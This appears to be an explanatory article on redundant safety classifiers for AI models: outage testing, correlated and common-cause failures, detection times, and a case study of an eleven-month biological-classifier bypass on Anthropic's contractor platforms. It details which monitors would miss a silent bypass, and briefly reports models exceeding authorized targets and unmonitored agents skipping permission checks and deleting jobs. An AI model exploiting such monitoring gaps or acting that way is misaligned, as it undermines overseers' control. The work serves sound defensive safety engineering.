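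OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Because the comparison is between two models, it can't show how much the safeguards contribute.

### Testing the pager in the same run

A disable-one run can also test whether the right alert reaches an engineer. The team registers the isolated copy as a separate surface in the monitoring system, with the same alert rules as the live service. When the team switches off the layer, the monitor should send a page marked as a drill.

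The expected alert depends on the fault. In a fail-open service, an error or timeout should quickly trip the screening-rate alert. A classifier that always returns "allowed" won't trip it, so the team should expect a page from the canaries or the block-rate alert instead.

The layer has to stay off long enough for the canary alert to page someone. The alert takes two to three minutes, while a run of 1,000 probes might finish in 100 seconds. If engineers restored the layer as soon as the probes finished, the page would never come, and they might wrongly conclude that the alert was broken. The test should keep the layer off until the page arrives or a deadline, such as ten minutes, passes.

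The team records when the fault began, when the page arrived and when someone acknowledged the page. A missing page counts as a failure even if the remaining layers blocked enough probes. The engineer on call can occasionally leave a drill page unacknowledged to check that it moves on to the second engineer.

If every nightly test paged a person, people would soon lose patience. Most runs can send their pages to a program that only confirms receipt, with perhaps one drill a month reaching a real phone. Netflix runs Chaos Monkey only during working hours so that engineers can respond quickly if something breaks, and most pager drills could follow the same rule. An occasional night drill is still worthwhile, because daytime drills may not reveal an out-of-date phone number on the night schedule.

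Each drill page should name the isolated copy and give an end time, so engineers treat a page about any other surface as real, even during a drill.

### Keeping the off switch out of production

A switch that disables a classifier is a hazard. Someone could leave the classifier off after a test, copy the test setting to the live service, or use the switch to avoid false alarms. The flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms, reported by The Next Web, shows that an internal bypass can stay in use for months.

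The safest design puts no switch in the service. Engineers can cause an error or timeout by blocking the test copy's network connection to the classifier. To produce the constant answers, they can connect the copy to a small stand-in program that always returns the same verdict. The test then runs the same service code that users reach in production. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş added switches to their gateway's code, controlled by settings on the machine that ran it. That is reasonable for a research system, but a public service built that way would have off switches in production.

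Production servers should accept verdicts only from classifiers that can prove their identity with a cryptographic key, and the stand-in program should never have that key. The test copy should accept only test accounts and be unreachable from the public internet.

Every injected fault should expire automatically, for example after 30 minutes. A separate system should enforce this limit, so that a crashed test program can't leave the layer off. When the time is up, that system can delete the test copy, which is safer than relying on a command to switch the layer back on.

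Two people should approve any new type of fault or any change to the test's permissions. Requiring two approvals for every nightly run would be impractical, and people would probably start approving runs without checking them. Scheduled runs can instead use an approved script that permits only specified faults in a specified environment. A run outside the schedule, or one that uses a helpful-only model, should need two new approvals.

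Each use should create a log entry that the person running the test can't edit, and should notify the safeguards team. If a stand-in verdict or an injected fault appears on a live surface, the monitor should page someone immediately, even if the screening rate hasn't fallen.

Some live services will still need to exempt approved customers from classifiers. *Section 2*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, lists access controls for classifier exemptions among the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Operators should keep these exemptions separate from the test system, so that permission to run a test with one classifier switched off never includes permission to exempt a real account.

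## How far independent layers limit the harm from an outage

A test that disables one layer shows how well the remaining layers block harmful requests, but almost nothing about how often several layers would go down at once. Operators have to check separately whether their layers miss the same requests and whether they go down at the same time. Two classifiers with very different training might rarely miss the same request but could still crash together if they run on the same servers.

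AI companies have published little evidence on either point. The best data come from older research on safety-critical software and from industrial equipment. Figures without a named source are illustrative.

### Layers that miss the same requests

Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, an output classifier misses 5% and the model's refusal training misses 20%. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss 0.1% of harmful requests (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20). Without the input classifier, the other two miss 1%. Losing the output classifier instead would raise this to 2%, because it has the lowest miss rate of the three.

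This multiplication works only if a request that gets past one layer is no harder than usual for the others. In practice it often is harder. An unusually technical request, for example, may be difficult for every layer to recognize. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two layers miss a particular request, and let E stand for the average over all harmful requests. If the layers' errors on any single request are independent, then:

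E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁]E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂)

The left side is the share of requests that both layers miss. The product on the right estimates that share by simple multiplication, and the covariance corrects the estimate. The covariance is positive if the same requests tend to be hard for both layers, and negative if requests that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

For example, suppose 95% of harmful requests are easy and each of two layers misses 1% of them. The other 5% are hard, and each layer misses 80% of those. Each layer then misses 4.95% of all harmful requests, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.245%. But the share that both layers actually miss is:

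0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.80² ≈ 0.032

That is 3.2%, about 13 times the independent estimate. Nearly all of these misses are hard requests.

If each layer finds a different 5% of requests hard, each layer's miss rate is still 4.95%, but only 0.09% of requests get past both, which is lower than if their misses were independent.

| Requests the two layers find hard | Missed with both on | Missed with one off | Increase |
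|---|---|---|---|
| The same 5% | 3.2% | 4.95% | 1.5 times |
| Unrelated (independent misses) | 0.245% | 4.95% | 20 times |
| A different 5% for each | 0.09% | 4.95% | 56 times |

With one of two layers off, the service misses whatever the other layer misses, however much the two overlap. If disabling a layer only slightly increases the share of harmful requests that gets through, that layer may have been adding little. The total share that gets through is therefore a better measure than the increase, and the 97% minimum in the earlier test is based on that total. In a service with three or more layers, the overlap among the remaining ones still matters during an outage.

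The combined miss rate also depends on the mix of requests. If half of all harmful requests were hard instead of 5%, 32% of harmful requests would get past both layers when the two share the same weakness. People who keep trying to misuse a model will tend to repeat whatever has worked, so live traffic may contain more hard requests than the probe set. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) similarly warns that the measured reliability of ordinary software applies only to the kind of use in the test.

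Operators can measure how much the layers' misses overlap by counting joint misses in the stored verdicts. In the invented example with 1,000 probes, the input classifier missed 13% and the other layers together missed 1.8%. If those misses were independent, about 2.3 probes would be expected to get past all the layers, and two did. Two misses are too few to confirm independence, because the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%, three times the rate expected under independence.

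### What software engineers found

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Supporters assumed that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before they ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the programs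 had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures, a tenth as many.

Some of the shared faults came from common misconceptions. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of the computer's limited precision. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs, and the shared faults they analyzed affected programs from both universities.

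The experiment used one problem and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and colleagues report that three-version systems built from these programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of those systems, however, were less reliable than some single programs.

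Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already offered an explanation. In their model, each input *x* has a difficulty θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams use the same methods and have no contact, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

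A variance can't be negative, so joint failures are always at least as common as independence predicts. They are exactly as common only if every input is equally difficult. In a small example that Littlewood and colleagues constructed, a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Independence predicts that two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the model gives 0.37%, which is 110 times as many.

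Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the formula uses a covariance instead of the variance, as it does for two guardrail layers. Different methods reduce joint failures, and in theory the covariance can be negative. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real project, and concluded that engineers have to measure the dependence.

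Two classifiers that start from different random settings but learn from the same data are close to Eckhardt and Lee's case. A linear probe and a separate text classifier are closer to Littlewood and Miller's, because their inputs differ. The second pair might therefore share fewer failures, but only testing on the same test cases can show whether it does.

### Layers that go down together

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several layers at once. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* attributes such a failure to a root cause, which is why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which is why the others failed too. If an expired security certificate stops two classifiers, the expiry is the root cause and their use of the same certificate is the coupling factor. Operators can renew the certificate before it expires, give each classifier its own, or do both.

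Safety engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose each of two layers is down for a fraction *q* of the time, and shared outages last about as long as others. Then:

share of time both are down ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If each of two layers is down 0.1% of the time and a tenth of that downtime is shared, both are down at once about 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down about 0.0001% of the time, or 32 seconds a year.

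Adding a third layer would barely help if the shared faults disabled that layer as well. Halving the proportion of shared outages would cut the 53 minutes to about 27. So once a service has two layers, separating them may improve availability more than adding another.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They concentrated on dangerous failures that automatic checks don't detect, such as a shutdown valve that won't close. For seven groups of equipment, they suggested values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. Reliability calculations that used the lower values may therefore have been too optimistic. The results varied a lot between installations, so each operator needs its own figure.

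No AI company appears to have published a β for its guardrails, and figures for valves are a poor substitute. The β model also fits guardrails only roughly. Rausand notes that many common-cause models treat all components as alike. Guardrails differ, because a classifier can crash separately from the AI model while refusal training can't. Shared failures also don't have to start at the same moment. In Rausand's example, humidity in a room can damage several gas detectors, but they may fail at quite different times. Similarly, several classifiers trained on the same mislabeled data might start failing weeks apart because they went live at different times.

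Engineers can look for shared causes by listing what the layers have in common:

| What the layers share | How one fault can affect several layers | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration flag | One setting turns off every classifier | Give each layer its own setting and approval |
| Gateway | Requests that bypass it reach no classifier | Make the model's servers reject requests with no screening record |
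| Hardware pool | A memory shortage stops all the classifiers on those machines | Use separate machines or regions |
| Training data | Wrong labels teach several classifiers to allow the same harmful requests | Use different data and check the labels separately |
| Base model | An update weakens refusals and makes a linear probe's scores unreliable | Add a text classifier built on another model |
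| Deployment | One release raises every threshold | Release changes to one layer at a time |

Layers that share a flag, gateway or hardware pool go down together when it fails. Shared training data mainly makes layers miss the same requests. In the three-layer example, a fault that removed both classifiers would leave only refusal training, and the miss rate would rise from 0.1% to 20%.

In industrial safety, a layer of protection counts as independent only if engineers can demonstrate that it has no potential for a common-cause failure with any other layer they count, according to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*. By that standard, two classifiers behind the same gateway would not be independent, no matter how differently they were trained.

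Operators can't confirm that joint failures are very rare by waiting for one to happen. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. But an operator can review past incidents, as Hauge and colleagues did, and count how many affected more than one layer. If four of 40 outages were shared, the estimate of β would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%. That interval is too wide for a precise forecast, but it would rule out treating the outages as independent.

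### How much gets through before someone notices

The number of harmful requests that a service answers during an outage is roughly:

harmful requests per hour × hours undetected × chance that the remaining layers miss

The operator would add the time needed for repair to get a full count. At 200 harmful requests an hour and a 1% miss rate, a half-hour outage lets one request through, and an eleven-month outage lets through about 16,000. The Next Web reported a gap of eleven months on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but the traffic and miss rate here are invented.

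How long an outage lasts depends largely on how the operator looks for it. If a test runs every *T* hours and a fault is equally likely to start at any time between tests, the wait until the next test ranges from zero to *T* hours and averages *T* ÷ 2. A nightly test would therefore leave a fault undetected for 12 hours on average, and a monthly test for 15 days.

| Method of detection | Average time undetected | Harmful requests answered |
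|---|---|---|
| Canary every minute, page after three failures | 2.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| Nightly test | 12 hours | 24 |
| Weekly test | 3.5 days | 168 |
| Monthly test | 15 days | 720 |

The tests have to cover the live service, since a CI run on a separate copy wouldn't find a live routing fault. They also have to catch faults reliably. If each test has only a 50% chance of catching the fault, the average time to detect it rises from half the interval between tests to one and a half intervals. With a nightly test, that is an increase from 12 hours to 36.

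Operators can detect shared faults sooner by staggering their tests. If they test two layers on the same day each week, a fault that affects both goes unnoticed for 3.5 days on average. If they test the layers half a week apart, the average falls to 1.75 days. An engineer who finds one layer down should check the other immediately.

The table assumes that misses are spread evenly across users, but they may not be. A 1% miss rate could mean everyone gets one answer per 100 attempts, or one person in 100 gets an answer every time. The distinction matters for weapons because Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A person who needs 30 answers would have to make about 3,000 requests in the first case and only 30 in the second.

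Harmful requests may also become more frequent during an outage, as people who notice the missing layer use the service more and tell others. Suppose users take six hours to notice a 24-hour outage, and harmful requests then jump from 200 to 2,000 an hour. At a 1% miss rate, the service would answer 372 harmful requests, compared with 48 if the rate had stayed at 200 an hour. There is no good public evidence on how often this happens, and if an outage has no visible sign, nobody may exploit it. As a precaution, operators could avoid announcing which safety layer is down until they have repaired it.

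### Anthropic's comparison with a jailbreak

In a footnote to its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered an outage in which its output classifiers go down and the service fails open, answering harmful requests instead of returning an error. The company would treat such a period as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" one in which universal jailbreaks were available. It expected these outages to be rare.

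Anthropic did not explain why an outage would be worse, but its red-teaming results suggest a reason. In a public challenge against an earlier classifier system, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Successful jailbreaks also tended to produce less detailed answers than an unguarded model would give. When a classifier is down, attackers don't have to spend time getting past it or lose detail in the answers by doing so.

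The other layers would remain in place during an outage, but Anthropic also wrote that widely known jailbreaks could get around refusal training in most AI models of the time. Refusals might therefore stop most casual requests but very few from a determined user. A single average miss rate for the remaining layers would not show that difference.

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten, or 72 to 144 hours in a 30-day month. A classifier with 99.9% availability would be down for 43 minutes in that month. Even if each minute of outage were ten times as harmful as a minute with a jailbreak available, the outage would equal only about seven hours of jailbreak availability. By this measure, short outages add little to a risk that Anthropic had already accepted, but an outage lasting months would far exceed it. The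 jailbreak figure was a forecast, though, and the company was less sure of its protection against someone who needed only a little help.

Anthropic said it would count jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as real vulnerabilities, and it listed stricter infrastructure checks as a possible response. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but the policy's summary of these protections doesn't set an uptime target.

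### False alarms, computing and cascades

More layers also block more harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the service wrongly blocks about 0.3%. At a million harmless requests a day, that is about 3,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for a single layer. To get back to 1,000, engineers would have to cut each layer's false-alarm rate by two-thirds. They would usually do this by raising each layer's threshold, which would make it miss more harmful requests.

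Anthropic faced a similar tradeoff. It used smaller classifiers in production than in the system that red-teamers had attacked, and it wanted them to raise fewer false alarms. It acknowledged that the deployed system might be less robust as a result.

Requiring two of the three layers in the first example to agree before blocking a request would almost eliminate independent false alarms, but misses would rise from 0.1% to 3.3%. Voting would also make outages more serious. If the input classifier failed and the service counted its missing verdict as "allowed", both remaining layers would have to flag a request to block it, and the miss rate would be 24%. Letting either remaining layer block on its own would reduce that to 1%, so a service that uses voting needs a separate rule for when a layer is missing.

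Running every classifier on every request also uses computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade escalated 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which therefore did about one-eighteenth of the work it would have done on all the traffic.

A cascade sends the second classifier only the requests that the first one flags, which reduces the second's traffic but also reduces redundancy. Suppose one classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and another misses 5%, independently. In parallel, where either can block a request, they miss 0.5%. In a cascade, where both must flag a request to block it, they miss 14.5%. A more sensitive first stage would lower the cascade's miss rate but send more traffic to the second.

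If the first stage breaks and gives everything a low score, the second stage receives nothing and the cascade stops blocking. Rausand classes this as a functional dependency, since one component needs another's output to do its job. If the service responded by sending all traffic to the larger classifier, that classifier's load would rise about 18-fold and it might crash too. Rausand calls this a cascading failure, in which a failed component shifts its load to others until they also fail.

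A partial remedy is to send the larger classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the first stage has passed. At the 5.5% escalation rate, this would increase the larger classifier's work by about 17%. Engineers would learn from the sample what the first stage was missing, and a sudden rise in harmful exchanges could reveal a fault. But the sample would give almost no protection during an outage, because the other 99% would still go unchecked.

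### Several different layers or one stronger one

In 2025, Anthropic said that if jailbreaks became too common, it could add layers that work differently, such as classifiers that read the model's internal activations, or run a more sophisticated classifier that needs more computing power.

The main argument for different layers is that improving a single one gets harder over time. Littlewood and colleagues describe this pattern in software, where testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so later repairs bring smaller gains. They also cite an experiment in which adding a second version prevented about 70% of the failures the main version would have had alone. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. But if one model writes every version,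 or generates the training data for every classifier, they may all share its blind spots.

A single stronger layer is easier to run than two independent ones because it has one threshold to calibrate and one component to watch. It can also be more accurate than the pair. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second version that is very different from the first may still be a bad choice if it is much less reliable than another version built with the better method. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between engineers, which helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Two classifier teams that couldn't share red-teaming results would have the same problem.

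The choice also depends on how the designs perform in a long outage. The table compares a strong classifier that misses 2% of harmful requests with pairs of weaker ones that each miss 4.95%, as in the earlier example. The figures are based on 200 harmful requests an hour, or 144,000 in 30 days, and exclude any effect of refusal training.

| Design | Misses in a normal month | Misses if one classifier is down all month |
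|---|---|---|
| One stronger classifier | 2,880 | 144,000 |
| Two that find the same requests hard | About 4,600 | About 7,100 |
| Two that find different requests hard | About 130 | About 7,100 |

The pair with different weaknesses is better in both columns. Choosing between the strong classifier and the pair with the same weakness is harder. That pair misses about 1,700 more requests than the classifier in a normal month but about 137,000 fewer in the month-long outage, so it would let fewer through overall if such an outage happened more than about once every six and a half years. With good monitoring, a month-long outage should be much rarer than that, and the strong classifier would be the better choice.

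The second classifier provides this protection only if it keeps running when a fault stops the first. If one configuration flag controls both, turning that flag off for a month would let all 144,000 requests past the classifiers, as many as with a single classifier.

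## Eleven months without biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms

One configuration flag kept Anthropic's biological classifiers from working on a group of surfaces from May 2025 to April 2026. The incident, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report, is probably the clearest public example of a silent bypass.

The platforms collected feedback from contractors who help train and test models. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that these workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to attack the models. According to The Next Web, the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations, much as in an ordinary chat app. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day.

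Anthropic had meant the flag for internal use only. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The outage began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so the platforms had no earlier period of normal operation to compare it with.

An internal exemption can be legitimate, because people who study dangerous requests sometimes need to get past the classifiers. Anthropic's own teams worked on the same infrastructure as the contractors, whose traffic mistakenly carried the exemption flag too. Turning off the logging is harder to justify, because a classifier can record its result without blocking anyone.

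Anthropic also exempts some customers from its classifiers, but it vets them first. The contractors were vetted by outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even CB-1 threat actors, Anthropic's term for those who aim to make known chemical or biological weapons rather than new ones. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

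### Which layers were left

The accounts in The Next Web, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) don't specify whether the models on these platforms kept their refusal training. A normal released model would have kept it, because a flag in the serving code can't change the weights. But companies also test unfinished models on feedback platforms, and these may refuse less. Some red-teaming also uses helpful-only models.

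It isn't clear which models the contractors used. Clubic names Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic announced those in June 2026, two months after the gap closed. The contractors could only have used early versions during the gap, and older models must have handled most of the traffic.

If refusal training was in place, it would probably have stopped many casual requests for help with a weapon but few requests from determined people.

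The three accounts also don't explain how Anthropic found the gap or what it changed to close it. Clubic places the discovery after the February 2026 Risk Report. In April, the month the gap ended, an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate security incident on the same platforms. The investigation of that incident may have revealed the flag, but this is a guess.

### The review of old conversations

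Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could check for misuse afterward. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to read every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Transcripts | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| People in deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
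| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, but found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reasonable evidence against widespread, obvious misuse, but weaker evidence that no single contractor misused a model, because it depends on what Sonnet 5 flagged and the published accounts don't give its miss rate. The classifiers in Cunningham and colleagues' trial flagged one query in 2,000, a rate that would have produced about 66,500 flags in 133 million exchanges. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and Sonnet 5 was looking for high-risk material in a different kind of traffic. But the size of the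 difference shows how much the result could depend on the threshold.

Sonnet 5 also read the human side of each conversation, and some questions look harmless until you see the answer. As a Claude model, it may share blind spots with the Claude models that wrote the replies. If they missed the danger in a request because of how it was phrased, Sonnet 5 might miss it too.

The review of the red-teaming transcripts has a more specific weakness. Anthropic thought that a threat actor could have got in through a red-teaming job, and that person's conversations would have looked like red-teaming. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts. If none of the 30 was concerning, the 95% upper limit on the number of concerning transcripts in the whole group is still about 34. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people perhaps a week and would have removed this uncertainty for everything Sonnet 5 flagged.

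The length of the conversations provides only limited reassurance, because a person can spread a project over many short ones. According to the argument ai.rud.is relays, serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated use over weeks. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges in the eleven months, so grouping the transcripts by contractor would test the argument better than measuring each conversation separately.

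Anthropic could also measure how much the review missed. Engineers could mix several hundred known harmful conversations, such as those from the red-teaming exercises, into the transcripts and count how many Sonnet 5 flagged. Reading a random sample of unflagged material would help less because serious misuse is rare. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the rate of missed misuse could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 133,000 exchanges across the whole period.

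### What Anthropic had promised in 2025

In May 2025, the month the gap opened, Anthropic committed to inventorying deployed models by surface and testing safeguards for consistency across surfaces. Either measure should have revealed the gap within weeks if applied to the contractor platforms.

Anthropic has since written that its February 2026 Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The inventory may have left the platforms out, or it may have listed them without anyone checking whether the classifiers worked there. The word "deployed" may have contributed, because people can easily take it to mean products that customers use. Anthropic's rules also required a safeguards review before it put an existing model on a new surface. The contractor platforms were probably older than the safeguards, in which case they would never have counted as new.

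Describing safeguards by model can hide this kind of gap. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes its blocking classifiers for chemical and biological misuse as "deployed with all recent frontier models". Someone could have written the same sentence in good faith in January, when the classifiers were running on the public products but not on the contractor platforms.

A more reliable inventory would start from the credentials that can reach a model, because every surface needs one, even if nobody thinks of it as a product. For each credential, the inventory would list who uses it, which layers should be active, and when those layers last blocked a canary request. The contractor platforms would have appeared on the list with no record of a blocked canary request.

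### Which checks would have caught it

Nobody has published a test of this, so the table is an analysis based on how the flag reportedly worked.

| Check | Would it have caught the gap? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Process health | No | The classifiers could run normally for everyone else |
| Alert on a drop in blocks | No | The platforms had no earlier blocks to compare with |
| Disable-one test in a test environment | No | It tests a copy of the service with known settings |
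| Canary request from a customer account | No | It takes a route where the classifiers worked |
| Canary request from a contractor account | Yes, within minutes | The service would have answered it |
| Independent request count | Yes, unless the monitor accepted the flag as an exemption | The screening rate would have been zero |
| Alert on the flag | Only if it reported where the flag was active | The flag may never have changed |
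| Reading a random sample of transcripts | Probably, but slowly | High-risk conversations were rare |

The canary is the strongest of these checks because it tests the reply itself, so it would detect the failure even if a flag had turned off the classifiers' logging. With one canary a minute and a page after three failures, an engineer would have been alerted after roughly 800 exchanges instead of 133 million. The canary would have had to be a phrase that only the classifier blocks, because the model might refuse a harmful prompt on its own.

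An independent count would have worked just as quickly, provided the monitor checked exemptions against something other than the "internal use" flag, such as whether the account belonged to an employee. Monitors have to allow for requests that are permitted to skip screening, and the flag appeared to mark such requests. If the monitor had excluded every flagged request, the contractors' traffic would have dropped out of the calculation and the screening rate would have looked perfect.

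An alert on configuration changes might also have missed the gap, because it existed from the first day of the safeguards and there may have been no later change to report. A daily list of every surface where the flag was active, with the number of people using each one, would have been more useful, because someone would probably have asked why an internal exemption covered tens of thousands of outsiders. An expiry date on the flag would also have helped, because a person would have had to renew it.

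A disable-one test could have falsely reassured engineers. If they had switched off the biological classifiers in a test copy and found that refusals still blocked 90% of harmful probes, they would have learned something about how much harm an outage might do, but not that one was already under way. Probes in CI would have found the gap only if the test environment included the contractor platforms with their actual flag settings.

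Reading transcripts at random is the least certain check. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors for misaligned behavior cover 0.2% of some internal traffic. If reviewers had read the same share of the contractors' transcripts, they would have had a 91% chance of seeing at least one of the 1,197 high-risk ones over the eleven months, and a 12% chance of seeing at least one of the 62 from ordinary contractor work. A reviewer who saw one would also have had to notice that it had no classifier verdict, instead of treating it as a successful jailbreak.

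An engineer who received even a good alert might have looked up the platform, seen the internal-use flag and closed the alert as expected behavior. To prevent this, an operator could require whoever closes such an alert to name who approved the exemption and which users it covers.

### The API key incident

The outside tip in April 2026 was about a few contractors at data-labeling vendors who had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key (a credential that lets software call a model). They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

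The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. According to thezvi, the company also reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. He agreed that use for biological weapons was unlikely, and worried more that someone might have used the answers to train a competing model.

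The 90-minute response shows that Anthropic can act quickly once it knows about a problem. But nearly all of the exposure came in the weeks before the tip, and the length of that period depended on how soon the problem was detected. The classifiers may have been missing for the same reason as in the larger incident, since the access ran through the vendors' environment, where no traffic was being blocked at the time.

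A canary would have revealed that the classifiers were missing, but not that someone was using a key improperly. Detecting that required another check, such as an alert for any key used to call a model its owner had not been assigned. That alert could have gone off on the first call to Mythos Preview.

### The revised risk rating

Anthropic retroactively raised its February 2026 rating of the risk that its models would contribute to known types of chemical or biological weapon from "very low" to "low". The rating did not return to "very low" after the gap was closed. Clubic and thezvi both report the current assessment as low but not negligible.

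One reason is probably that the discovery raised doubts about the rest of the company's systems. Anthropic wrote that it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sensible, because if a gap this large can last eleven months, the absence of other known gaps is weak evidence that there are none.

The same Risk Report gives more reason for the worry. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions made it start other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic found out because one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. thezvi also points to 141,006 occasions when models in an evaluation had unintended internet access, which Anthropic noticed only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.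 In both cases, as with the API key, the company learned of the problem from its side effects or from outsiders' actions rather than from an alarm designed to detect it.

Anthropic also raised a second rating in the report from very low to low, because of recent cybersecurity incidents rather than the contractor platforms. This rating, which is easy to confuse with the first, concerns models that act against their developers' intentions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on this second rating.

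Readers of the report disagree about how serious the gap was. The Next Web considered it more serious than the higher misalignment rating, which most coverage led with, or the disclosure of the unreleased Model 2. ai.rud.is reported Anthropic's finding of no concerning misuse, but argued that a gap that also disabled its own logging is "not a minor incident regardless of outcome". thezvi thought the low rating reasonable for now and was glad that Anthropic had disclosed the problem, but was more troubled by how long such mistakes last. He also wrote that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance they had found a route that had none.

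He disagrees with Anthropic mainly about sustained use. He argues that a person who already has most of the necessary skills may be stuck on one step, so a single answer could make a big difference. If he is right, the short conversations are much less reassuring, and the review's miss rate matters more. Anthropic's argument is stronger for beginners, who would need help with many steps.

Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a competitor, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's record is worse than its competitors' or whether it is just more open about its failures.

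Outside checks of the account are also limited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of the Risk Reports but had not done so when the August report came out. In October, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They reviewed only that section, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and did not examine the contractor transcripts or the review by Sonnet 5.
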